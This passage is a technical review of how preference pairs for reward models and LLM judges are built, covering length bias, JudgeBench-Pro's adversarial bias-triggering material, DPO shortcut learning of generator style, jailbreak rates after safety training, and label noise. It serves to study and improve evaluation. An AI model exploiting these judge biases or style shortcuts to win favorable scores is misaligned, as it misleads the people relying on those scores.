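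Li and colleagues also polished and lengthened JudgeBench responses, but their paper gives no accuracies for those versions. JudgeBench was the only existing benchmark they altered, because its pairs come from a single model and have objective labels. In a mixed-source pair, the two responses already differ in style, so a rewrite would mix the new difference with the old one. If people chose the better response, their preference may not hold for the rewritten text. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o for the rewriting because it had written the originals, so no other model's style entered the text.

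The last two columns show how often each judge was right in both orders on JudgeBench and on JudgeBench-Pro, an adversarial version in which another team added material designed to trigger judges' biases. The drops range from 15 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 51 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged over both orders fell from 60.7% to 22.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the added material must have drawn it towards wrong answers as well as any inconsistency it caused between the two orders. JudgeBench-Pro has 1,178 pairs, compared with JudgeBench's 350, and covers biases other than length and format. The drops therefore indicate how badly a deliberate attack can mislead a judge, and overstate the effect of an accidental difference in length.

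### Longer responses across seven languages

Unlike padded responses, ordinary long responses are often longer because they contain more content. When Soumik's five judges compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, each chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. A fair test of length bias on ordinary text needs to account for differences in content, for example by comparing the judges' choices with people's.

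*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of unaltered responses in seven languages. The judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%, so the annotators shared most of the judges' apparent preference for length.

The excess depends on how much the lengths differ. For overall quality, judges chose the longer response 0.2 points less often than people did when the lengths differed by under 25%, but 9.1 points more often when one response was at least twice as long as the other. The excess also varied with the question, averaging 6.5 points when judges assessed which response sounded more natural and 1.4 points for relevance.

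In English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, the judges chose longer responses between 7.5 and 8.9 points more often than people did. In Hindi, where people favored longer responses especially often, the judges chose them 2.8 points less often than people did, and in Yoruba 0.7 points less often. Both gaps came close to zero once the researchers left out three small judges that often failed to give a usable verdict. The differences between languages are uncertain because English has 125 prompts while the other languages have 19 or 20 each, and because the set of models that wrote the responses varied by language.

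PRIMEAPE uses unaltered responses, so it avoids rewriting errors but can't isolate the effect of length. Its pairs are mixed-source, and the longer response may also differ from the shorter one in content and style. One annotator labelled each pair and a second person reviewed it, so the human figures also reflect some individual taste.

### How large a difference within a pair matters

For a test set, the balance of directions matters most. Let t be the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the form that a reward model favors, and s the share in which the rejected response has it. If E, N and H are the reward model's easy, normal and hard accuracy, its expected score is

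accuracy = tE + sH + (1 − t − s)N.

Suppose one response in every pair is more elaborate than the other. The 2024 Skywork model would score 67.8% if the chosen response were the more elaborate one in half of the pairs, and 72.0% if it were in 60% of them. The same change would add only 0.4 points to the best 2025 model's score. A 60:40 split would be hard to notice in a single JudgeBench score because, with 350 pairs, chance alone moves an accuracy in this range by up to 5 points either way.

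The coding pairs that Claude 3 Haiku wrote for another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, are much less balanced, with the wrong answer longer in 81% of them. An imbalance that large would lower the 2024 model's accuracy to 54.7%, about 20 points below normal, while the best 2025 model would still score 94.3%. These are rough upper limits on the effect of length, because the calculation treats every length difference as if it were as large as the ones RM-Bench creates on purpose.

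The size of the length difference matters too. PRIMEAPE suggests that judges, on average, favor length more than people do only when the gap exceeds 25%. Reward models may be more sensitive, since Wang and colleagues got a large gain from style control on RM-Bench's chat pairs, which differed in length by only 16% on average.

Much smaller imbalances matter in training, because the same tendency repeats across thousands of pairs. *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier research in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and reward models trained on those datasets developed a much stronger link between length and score. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward model whose only input was which response was longer would learn to score that response log(p/(1 − p)) points higher, where p is the share of pairs in which the longer response is chosen.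 That is 0.24 points at 56% and 0.53 at 63%.

A bonus of this size is more likely to change a verdict when the two responses are close in content. In the example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct sentence led the wrong one by only 0.01 points, so even the smaller bonus would have decided the comparison. Single-source pairs often have small gaps in content because the same model wrote both responses. A 56:44 imbalance in length can therefore be worth removing from training data even if it would barely affect a benchmark score.

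## Does training on one model's responses work better?

The size of a confound in a dataset doesn't alone determine how much it harms training. Several studies have tested the effect by training the same policy model on different sets of preference pairs, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, pairs written entirely by the policy model produced much safer models than pairs from several sources. In others, fixed-role pairs worked as well as judged data from many models, or as well as single-source pairs sorted by a verifier. Much of the conflict goes away when the studies are grouped by what determined the preference label rather than by how many models wrote the responses.

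### Seven ways of making pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of making preference pairs. (They are a different team from the one that studied Claude 3 Haiku's coding pairs.) They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model to imitate 100,000 example responses, half from UltraFeedback and half from SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. They then used each method to make a set of pairs from the same 10,000 prompts, and trained a copy of each model on each set with DPO.

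When the prompts came from UltraFeedback, each model's average score on five general tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness differed by at most two points between training sets. But on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, all six models scored higher, by 4 to 11 points, when trained on pairs whose chosen response was written by GPT-4o than when trained on self-generated pairs. All five tests are usually multiple-choice, so they would not detect most changes in how a model writes.

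The sets gave very different results when the prompts came from SafeRLHF. The researchers sent each trained model 100 harmful requests, such as one for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and a 5 counted as a successful jailbreak.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | Jailbreaks, average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
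| The one people preferred in SafeRLHF | Policy model's own | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy model's own | 56% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | Policy model's own | 50% | 55% |
| Best from 6 models of similar size, by reward model | Worst from the same 6 | 26% | 28% |
| Best from 11 models, by reward model | Worst from the same 11 | 30% | 22% |
| Original SafeRLHF pair, labelled by people | Same pair | 27% | 26% |
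| Policy model's own best, by reward model | Policy model's own worst | 16% | 14% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for every model, but some of the differences are small. Qwen2 7B had a rate of 27% with its own responses and 30% with the 11-model pool, and a gap of that size on 100 requests could easily be chance. The ranking is more convincing because it held across six models, and a repeat with prompts from another safety dataset supported it.

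Wang and colleagues also report an older measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase. On that measure, the 11-model pool did better than self-generated pairs for five models and tied for the sixth. GPT-4o's ratings are more credible, because a model can refuse without using a stock phrase. Mistral 7B v0.3, trained on its own responses, had a jailbreak rate of 68% on the older measure and 3% by GPT-4o's ratings. The disagreement between the two measures suggests that the pooled data taught models the standard wording of a refusal, which is a matter of style.

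The published tables don't include rates for the models before DPO, so they don't show whether the sets with the highest rates made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

### A loss that falls too fast

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues looked at the DPO loss during training. This loss always starts at log 2, about 0.69, because the policy and reference models start out identical. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps. With self-generated pairs, it fell slowly and stayed relatively high. The researchers took the sudden drop as a sign that the model had found a shortcut.

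A small change in the model can cause this. Suppose both responses are 300 tokens long and β is 0.1, as in these experiments. If training makes each token of the chosen response 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one 5% less likely, the implicit reward gap reaches 3.0 and the loss falls to 0.05. A slight shift towards GPT-4o's wording throughout the text could do that without changing which requests the model refuses.

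Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the classifier's scores clustered near 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more on self-generated pairs. Across all six models, jailbreak rates were lowest when the classifier separated the pairs moderately well. The researchers call this a "sweet spot" because a model learns surface patterns from pairs that are too easy to separate and gets too weak a signal from pairs that are too hard.

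Moderate separability is a poor target in itself. There is little evidence that it works best, because the datasets differed in who wrote and who labelled the responses, and no experiment varied separability alone. A classifier can also separate responses by content. In a safety dataset, refusals ought to be easy to tell from harmful instructions, so a high score may mean that the labels are good.

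### Controlling length, format and relevance

Wang and colleagues then tried to remove three likely cues from the set that paired human-preferred responses with the model's own. Before any change, the jailbreak rate was 51%, the same as the result for Llama 2 7B.

| Change to the pairs | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Average lengths matched | 49% |
| Speaker labels, list symbols and other stray formatting removed | 60% |
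| Only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so none of these results is clearly different from no change. They make it unlikely that length, formatting or relevance alone caused most of the harm. Other aspects of style could still have caused it, because each control kept the same two sources and every other difference between them. Sun and colleagues could still identify a response's writer 95% of the time after removing Markdown and punctuation, and DPO could have used the same remaining cues.

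Labeling, rather than style, could explain the highest rates. In the three sets with those rates, nobody checked which response was safer. The policy models had already been trained on SafeRLHF, so they presumably refused some requests, and those refusals became the rejected responses regardless of what the other responses said. In the other four sets, a person or a reward model had compared the responses. The paper describes a variant in which a reward model also labels the pairs of GPT-4o and self-generated responses. Results for this variant would help separate the two explanations, but the results tables have no separate row for it.

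### Fixed roles against a judged pool

The harm extends beyond safety. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on its usual judged, many-model dataset and on the five fixed-role versions they had made from it. Across four tests, the judged dataset raised the average score by 4.80 points, while the fixed-role versions changed it by −0.14 points on average (range −0.88 to +0.67). The difference was largest on IFEval's checkable instructions, where the judged dataset raised the score by 7.79 points and the fixed-role versions lowered it by 0.31.

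They also trained six other policy models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on one of the fixed-role versions. All six did better when trained on the judged dataset, and training on the fixed-role pairs left three of them worse than before.

During training on the fixed-role pairs, the policy model's implicit reward ranked the chosen response higher about 27 percentage points more often than it did with the judged data, but the resulting models performed worse on the tasks. Learning rates that worked well for the judged data also often caused a sharp drop in performance with the fixed-role pairs. Curci and colleagues attribute this to the generator-specific style they had measured in the pairs.

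### The delta learning hypothesis

Other experiments with fixed-role pairs succeeded. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a version of Tülu 3 8B that had not yet had preference training and trained it on 264,806 pairs in which Qwen2.5 3B always wrote the chosen response and Qwen2.5 1.5B the rejected one. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The Tülu 3 developers' own dataset, built with stronger generators and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. On OLMo 2 7B, the Qwen pairs gave 55.0 and the Tülu 3 dataset 54.8.

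Qwen2.5 3B itself scored 57.5, about the same as the policy model before training, so imitation can't explain the gain. Geng and colleagues argue that the model learned from the direction of the difference between the responses. They illustrated this with an artificial preference for bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the labels reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it wrote 6.1, close to the original number.

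The experiment was meant to show how much a model can learn from weak examples. It also shows that a small, consistent difference in style can have a large effect in DPO. A difference of one heading per pair produced responses that look nothing like any in the training data.

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) applies the method at a larger scale, using pairs in which Qwen3 32B always wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. The model got worse when trained further to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning, but improved when trained to prefer that reasoning to Qwen3 0.6B's. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the developers added judged pairs from a pool of models and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

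The judged pairs didn't help at first. The developers suspected that the newer models in their pool were all so good that the responses hardly differed in quality. The pairs became useful once the developers included responses from weaker models in every set of candidates and used the worst candidate as the rejected response. This widens the gap in quality, but it must also restore some of the link between source and label, because the weak models will usually lose. Preference training raised the 7B model's score on MATH from 65.1 to 79.6, but its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit constraints, rose only from 81.7 to 82.0.

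*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed-role pairs with single-source pairs, using mathematics problems and the reasoning model Nemotron 8B as the policy model. In the single-source set, DeepSeek R1 wrote every response, and correct answers were chosen over wrong ones. In the fixed-role set, the response from s1-7B was always chosen over the one from the smaller s1-3B, and nobody checked the answers. Both sets improved the policy model by similar amounts. Replacing s1-7B with stronger models barely changed mathematics scores but raised scores on science and code.

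They also tested how much the correctness of the answers matters. They used Nemotron 4B to generate all the responses to 3,500 problems and formed four sets of pairs.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Correct | 56.63% |

Training on any of the four sets raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% (wrong answers preferred to other wrong answers) and 73.0% (correct answers preferred to wrong ones). Even preferring wrong answers to correct ones helped. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

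That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how single-source pairs work. If the researchers paired two correct answers at random, the label carried no information. And if better reasoning tends to give correct answers, training the model to prefer wrong ones should have made its reasoning worse. Some of the improvement may therefore be a general effect of this kind of training, or noise. A gain of a point or two on a benchmark doesn't show that a model has learned the property the label records.

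### What DPO learns from each design

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived a formula that helps to compare the designs. Write q⁺(y|x) for the probability that y appears as the chosen response to prompt x, and q⁻(y|x) for the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

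π₀(y|x) · (q⁺(y|x) / q⁻(y|x))^(1/β).

When responses a and b appear together in the data, the odds that a is the chosen one are q⁺(a)q⁻(b) to q⁺(b)q⁻(a). The Bradley-Terry formula gives these odds as e^(r(a) − r(b)), so the implicit reward r is log(q⁺/q⁻), up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

With two generators in fixed roles, q⁺ is the chosen generator's distribution, g_c, and q⁻ is the rejected generator's, g_r. The reward becomes

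r(x, y) = log g_c(y|x) − log g_r(y|x).

The reward measures how much more likely the chosen generator was than the rejected generator to write the response. Correctness raises the reward only because the chosen generator is correct more often, and bullet points raise it in the same way if that generator uses more of them. Suppose the chosen generator uses bullet points in 70% of responses, the rejected generator in 30%, and the reference model in 50%, and nothing else differs. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of using bullet points would be (49/9)¹⁰ to 1, or about 23 million to 1. Real training stops well short of that policy, but the runaway use of headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues is a step toward it.

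With one generator and a verifier, let g be the generator's distribution, v(y) the chance that the verifier passes response y, and p the generator's pass rate on the prompt. Then q⁺ = g·v/p and q⁻ = g·(1 − v)/(1 − p), so

q⁺/q⁻ = v/(1 − v) × (1 − p)/p.

The generator's distribution cancels, which leaves only the chance of passing. A response gets no credit for sounding like a particular model.

If there are many generators, the pool's average distribution replaces g and also cancels, provided both responses are drawn at random from the same pool and labeled by the verifier rather than by source. In theory, then, the number of models in the pool makes no difference.

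In practice, a network can't compute v exactly, so it estimates v from whatever features help. If some models in the pool pass more often than others, each model's style is one of those features. Generating all the responses with one model removes only that cue.

The formula for fixed roles also explains how such pairs can work well in one study and badly in another. Two generators differ in both ability and style, and the proportions vary. In the Qwen2.5 pairs that Geng and colleagues used, chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, so training would not have rewarded a preference for long answers. The Qwen3 and Gemma pairs of Curci and colleagues did reward length, but their OLMo 2 pairs did not and still gave poor results, so length can't fully explain the poor results.

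The choice of generators doesn't fully explain the results either. Pairing chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B worked for the Olmo 3 developers but raised OLMo 2 1B's average by only 0.67 points. The Olmo 3 policy models were larger, and the pairs for the reasoning version included long reasoning, so the effect of a fixed-role dataset seems to depend on the model trained on it and on the kind of response.

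Always preferring the same model's responses can also pass on that model's faults. Qwen2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version, with average resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1 on three tests. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B to prefer the 3B model's responses over the 1.5B model's, its resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suggest this happened because the preferred model was the less safe of the two. That is probably only part of the reason, because resistance also fell to 79.1 with the original Tülu 3 data, and to 82.0 with pairs from two Llama models, even though the preferred Llama model was harder to jailbreak than the other.

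### Does the number of sources matter?

If the harm comes from the link between source and label, adding sources should have little effect while their roles stay fixed, and loosening the roles should help. The results in *More is Less* mostly fit this. The three sets with fixed roles averaged a 55% jailbreak rate. The three mixed sets whose labels came from comparing responses averaged 25%, and self-generated pairs had a rate of 14%. The mixed sets therefore achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement without being limited to one source. The 11-model pool had far more sources than the pairs of GPT-4o and self-generated responses, but less than half their jailbreak rate.

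Curci and colleagues tested the effect of using more generators without a judge to rank the responses. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score. For each prompt, two models from different tiers wrote responses, and the response from the higher tier became the chosen one. Top-tier responses were therefore always chosen and bottom-tier responses always rejected, while middle-tier responses appeared in both roles. Compared with the average fixed pair, this method raised the average score of three of the four policy models they trained, but Mistral 7B did not improve.

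They also built a set from seven models in which no model changed roles. The table averages the gains of the four policy models.

| Training pairs | Generators that change roles | Average gain, seven tests | Gain on IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generators (average of five combinations) | None | +0.4 | +1.5 |
| Seven generators | None | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| Nine generators in three tiers | Middle tier only | +1.0 | +6.6 |
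| Original pool, ranked by a judge | Many | +2.5 | +9.5 |

Going from two generators to seven in fixed roles helped only a little. Letting a third of the generators change roles brought a much larger gain on IFEval, closing about 64% of the gap to the judged data. Each set uses different generators, which could also affect the results. In the nine-model set, the link between generator and label was weaker, but knowing which two models wrote a pair was still enough to predict every label. The judged data also contain information about individual responses that no ranking of models can supply.

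Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen2.5 pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the original labels 80.5% of the time, so in the other 19.5% of pairs the smaller model's response became the chosen one. For a style feature that doesn't affect GPT-4o's choice, this would shrink the average gap between chosen and rejected responses by 39%. Training on the new labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. Of the results here, this one fits least well with the idea that the link between source and label does serious damage, because the new labels should then have produced a clearly better model.

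GPT-4o's labels introduced their own bias, which may have hidden some benefit. The model trained on them wrote responses about 200 characters longer on the prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for length, and scored lower there. But the simplest interpretation is that the link between source and label did little harm with these two generators. Such a link lets a model learn a shortcut, and how much harm that does depends on how else the sources differ.

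### The on-policy objection

The self-generated pairs in *More is Less* all came from the policy model. They were therefore on-policy, which could explain their advantage even if matched style had no effect. DPO changes the probabilities of the responses it trains on. With on-policy pairs, those are responses the model would actually give, but when GPT-4o writes the chosen response, training raises the probability of text the model would rarely produce.

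Some evidence suggests that on-policy data have an effect of their own. Pan and colleagues mixed responses from the policy model into existing data as rejected responses. With 10% on-policy data, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. With good chosen responses, the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. A match between the sources of the chosen and rejected responses can't have caused the AlpacaEval gains, because the policy model supplied only rejected responses.

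Pan and colleagues also proved that when the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy model keeps writing new rejected ones, DPO with a small β does almost the same thing as imitating the chosen responses. In their experiments on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2. This may be part of what happens early in training when a stronger model writes the chosen responses and the policy model writes the rejected ones. The result doesn't fully apply to *More is Less*, where the rejected responses stayed the same throughout training.

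A clean test would have one outside model write both responses, such as GPT-4o for a Llama policy model, but *More is Less* has no such set. The closest comparison is from Lee and colleagues, whose DeepSeek R1 pairs were single-source but not on-policy. These pairs did no better than fixed-role pairs, which suggests that the safety advantage of self-generated pairs may come partly from their being on-policy. This evidence is weak because the task was mathematics and DeepSeek R1 is much stronger than the two models in the fixed-role set.

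The same uncertainty affects the smaller gap in *More is Less*, between 25% for mixed sets with compared responses and 14% for self-generated pairs. The policy model was only one possible source in the six-model pool, so switching to self-generated pairs removed the other five sources and made all the data on-policy at the same time.

### From DPO to separate reward models

All of these experiments train a policy model, nearly always with DPO, and most of the policy models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A separate reward model doesn't write responses, so the on-policy question becomes whether its training pairs resemble the responses it will later score. A reward model trained on one generator's pairs may be better at scoring that generator's responses than those of other models.

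None of these studies trains separate reward models on single-source and mixed-source pairs while holding everything else equal. A verifier would make that experiment fairly simple. Three training sets could use the same prompts and the same number of pairs. In the first, a strong model would write every passing response and a weak model every failing one. In the second, the same two models would each write the passing response in half the pairs. In the third, one model would write both responses. Every label would be correct in all three sets, so differences in the reward models' accuracy on new single-source pairs would mostly reflect which model wrote which response.

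Until someone tests single-source training on reward models, the case for it rests on the loss they share with DPO. The derivation of log(q⁺/q⁻) uses only the Bradley-Terry formula, so training on fixed-role pairs also pushes a separate reward model to score responses by which model seems to have written them. The closest thing to a direct measurement of this effect comes from Curci and colleagues, who recorded training accuracy 27 points higher on fixed-role pairs without better results.

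## What is lost when one model writes every response?

When one model writes every response, both tests and training data depend on which tasks are easy or hard for that model and on which mistakes it does and doesn't make.

### A harder test for the generator

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently. They expected this to put GPT-4o at a disadvantage as a judge, because other judges may know the answers.

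To measure the handicap, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a second set of pairs, and both models judged both sets. As in the main test, they counted a model's verdicts as wrong if they contradicted each other when the order of the two responses was swapped.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

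Claude scored 19.5 points lower on its own pairs than on GPT-4o's, and fell behind GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, so a model's difficulty judging its own responses can't fully explain the drop. Tan and colleagues conclude that Claude, the stronger reasoner, also wrote pairs that are harder to judge in general.

The mix of subjects explains little of this. Knowledge questions make up 57% of Claude's 270 pairs and 44% of GPT-4o's 350. If GPT-4o's pairs had the same mix as Claude's, Claude would have scored 63.8% on them and GPT-4o 55.4%.

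Each judge wrote one of the two sets, so it is hard to separate a set's difficulty from the handicap of judging one's own pairs. Suppose Claude's pairs are d points harder for every judge, and judging its own pairs lowers a judge's score by h points. Claude scores 19.5 points lower on its own pairs than on GPT-4o's, so d + h = 19.5. GPT-4o scores 2.7 points lower on Claude's pairs than on its own, so d − h = 2.7. This gives d = 11.1 and h = 8.4.

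However, the two models may not have the same handicap. The four scores determine only the sum of the two handicaps, which is 16.8 points with a margin of error of up to 11 points. If GPT-4o had no handicap, Claude's would be the full 16.8 points, and Claude's pairs would be only 2.7 points harder. Judges that wrote neither set give a fairer comparison, and Tan and colleagues report that the gaps between these judges were similar on both sets.

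### Flaws that every response shares

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so anything that adds the same amount to both has no effect on it. Suppose a generator ends every explanation of rain with the false claim that raindrops are shaped like teardrops. A rater compares two of these explanations and chooses the clearer one. A simple scorer gives 2.0 points for the clearer explanation, 0.5 for the other, and w points for the false claim. The difference is

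(2.0 + w) − (0.5 + w) = 1.5,

and the loss is −log σ(1.5), or about 0.20, whether w is −3, 0 or +3. Its slope with respect to w is zero, so training never changes w. If another model later explains rain without the false claim, the scorer has learned nothing about whether that is an improvement.

A neural reward model has no separate weight for the teardrop claim. It usually starts from a language model that may already encode the facts, and it may generalise from other errors that raters did penalise. But the pairs contain no evidence about the claim.

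Nearly universal flaws cause a milder version of the problem. If a share s of the generator's responses contain the flaw, and the two responses in a pair are independent, exactly one of them contains it in 2s(1 − s) of pairs. That is 50% of pairs when s is 50%, but only 9.5% when s is 95%.

Pairing this generator with one that never makes the claim would create a contrast in every pair. That contrast helps only if the label reflects the flaw. For example, a verifier that searches for the letter u would accept a false statement about raindrops from any model.

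### Prompts that yield no pairs

A prompt is usable only if the generator both passes and fails on it. The table shows how often that happens with eight samples.

| Pass rate | Chance of at least one pass and one fail | Usable prompts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 77 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 992 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 77 |

If a developer starts with 1,000 prompts of each kind, 87% of the usable prompts come from the middle group. The reward model's training data then includes few of the prompts that are hardest for the generator. The developer would have to draw 69 samples for one of those prompts to have an even chance of yielding a pair.

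Pairs from very hard prompts may also be poor. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts with pass rates below 10%, partly because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly after nonsensical reasoning. Verifier errors also matter more when correct responses are rare. If the true pass rate is 1% and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect responses, about half of the accepted responses are wrong.

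The number of usable prompts depends on the generator. Of the same 1,400 knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to 347 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 233. For an experiment in which reward models chose among 16 responses, Malik and colleagues first tried generating the responses with several strong models of about 8 billion parameters. These models were right so often that their responses differed little in correctness, so the researchers switched to a weaker version of Tülu 3 8B.

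No single model suited every part of RewardBench 2 either. Malik and colleagues used particularly strong models for Precise Instruction Following because its constraints are difficult. Most recent models responded correctly to the safety prompts, which left few responses to reject, so the researchers used a pool of 12 models, including one with intentionally weak safety training. They also used system prompts to make some models respond incorrectly.

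### Noisier labels when nobody can verify the answer

Human raters may find similar responses harder to compare, whereas a program that searches for a "u" works equally well on similar and dissimilar ones. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often the researchers agreed with one another when comparing summaries. They agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from a model, but about 65% of the time when both were samples from one model trained by reinforcement learning.

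If each rater independently picks the better summary with probability a, two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². The 80% agreement on the easier pairs then implies that a is about 89%, and the 65% agreement on the same-model pairs implies about 77%. The label error rate roughly doubles, from 11% to 23%. A majority of three raters would be right about 87% of the time on the same-model pairs, so nearly matching one rater's accuracy on the easier pairs takes three times as many labels.

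This calculation fits another result from the project. In the training data, hired labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. If the researchers were equally accurate, the formula predicts that they would agree with a majority of three labelers 78% of the time. They agreed 77% of the time.

Using one source explains only part of the drop from 80% to 65%. A human summary and a model's summary may differ more in quality than two models' summaries do, and reinforcement learning can make a model's outputs more alike. When both summaries came from a small model trained only on examples, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Across the whole project, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time on average, so single-source pairs weren't always harder to label.

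Label noise reduces what a reward model can learn from each pair. If a share q of labels is wrong, the loss is lowest when the better response scores log((1 − q)/q) points higher than the worse one. That gap is 2.1 points with 11% errors but 1.2 points with 23%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) observed this shrinkage when a growing share of labels was deliberately flipped, as reward models' predicted probabilities for the winning response moved towards 50%.

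Annotators would still disagree to some extent whichever models wrote the responses. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these annotators disagreed about the better response in about 39% of pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

### Ties and clear choices between related models

Chatbot Arena provides a larger comparison, though of related models rather than two samples from the same model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million of its votes. Visitors called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, 43% between different sizes in one generation, and 35% between unrelated models. Ties were also more common between models with more similar wording.

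When visitors did choose a winner, however, their votes between relatives were more one-sided than expected. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues explain this with a model in which a visitor's impression of each response is its quality plus random noise. The probability that response i beats response j is

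Φ( (quality of i − quality of j) / (s√(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability, s is the size of the noise and ρ is the correlation between the noise in the two impressions. A visitor who happens to like a chatty tone gives similar credit to two chatty relatives, so this part of the noise cancels and their real differences matter more.

Similarity between responses therefore makes labels less accurate by narrowing the quality gap, but more accurate by reducing the noise in the comparison. If the quality gap halves but ρ rises from 0 to 0.75, the noise also halves and the rater is right as often as before. Labels get worse only if the gap shrinks proportionally more than the noise. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in these votes for two samples from the same model, and Bakshi and colleagues treat the extension from whole models to individual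 responses as a hypothesis.

Reward models also seem to be nearly as accurate on similar responses from different models as they are overall. On Chatbot Arena pairs that Frick and colleagues classed as similar, the reward model Athene-RM-70B matched visitors' choices 65.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% overall. That comparison excludes ties, where similarity seems to cause the most trouble.

### Why RewardBench 2 uses 20 models

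A reward model also has to score responses from models that didn't generate its training or test data. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected responses from 20 models, plus some written by people, partly because reward models slightly favor text from the language model they started from. The researchers had reward models rank responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than reward models built on Qwen or Tülu did, and the other families showed the same pattern.

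The comparison was between reward models, so the eight sets of responses didn't have to be equally good. The reward models' preference for responses from their own family was small but statistically significant, and it appeared with two sets of training data. A test whose chosen responses all come from one family could therefore favor reward models from that family. When both responses in a pair come from the same model, a fixed preference for its family cancels out, which makes the pair fairer but means it can't be used to detect the preference.

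Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling to see whether RewardBench 2 predicts performance in use. The weaker version of Tülu 3 8B generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' average scores on these benchmarks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. A test with many generators can therefore predict how well reward models select among one model's responses. The experiment doesn't show whether a single-generator test would have done worse, and a high correlation was easier to get because the reward models ranged from poor to excellent.

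### When the reward model and policy model have different origins

RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same version of Tülu 3 8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table leaves out three reward models that scored poorly on RewardBench 2.

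| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Policy model's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3 8B, with training prompts like those in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tülu 3 8B, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were the best at selecting responses but improved the policy model the least, even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B share a base model and tokenizer. The result held with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

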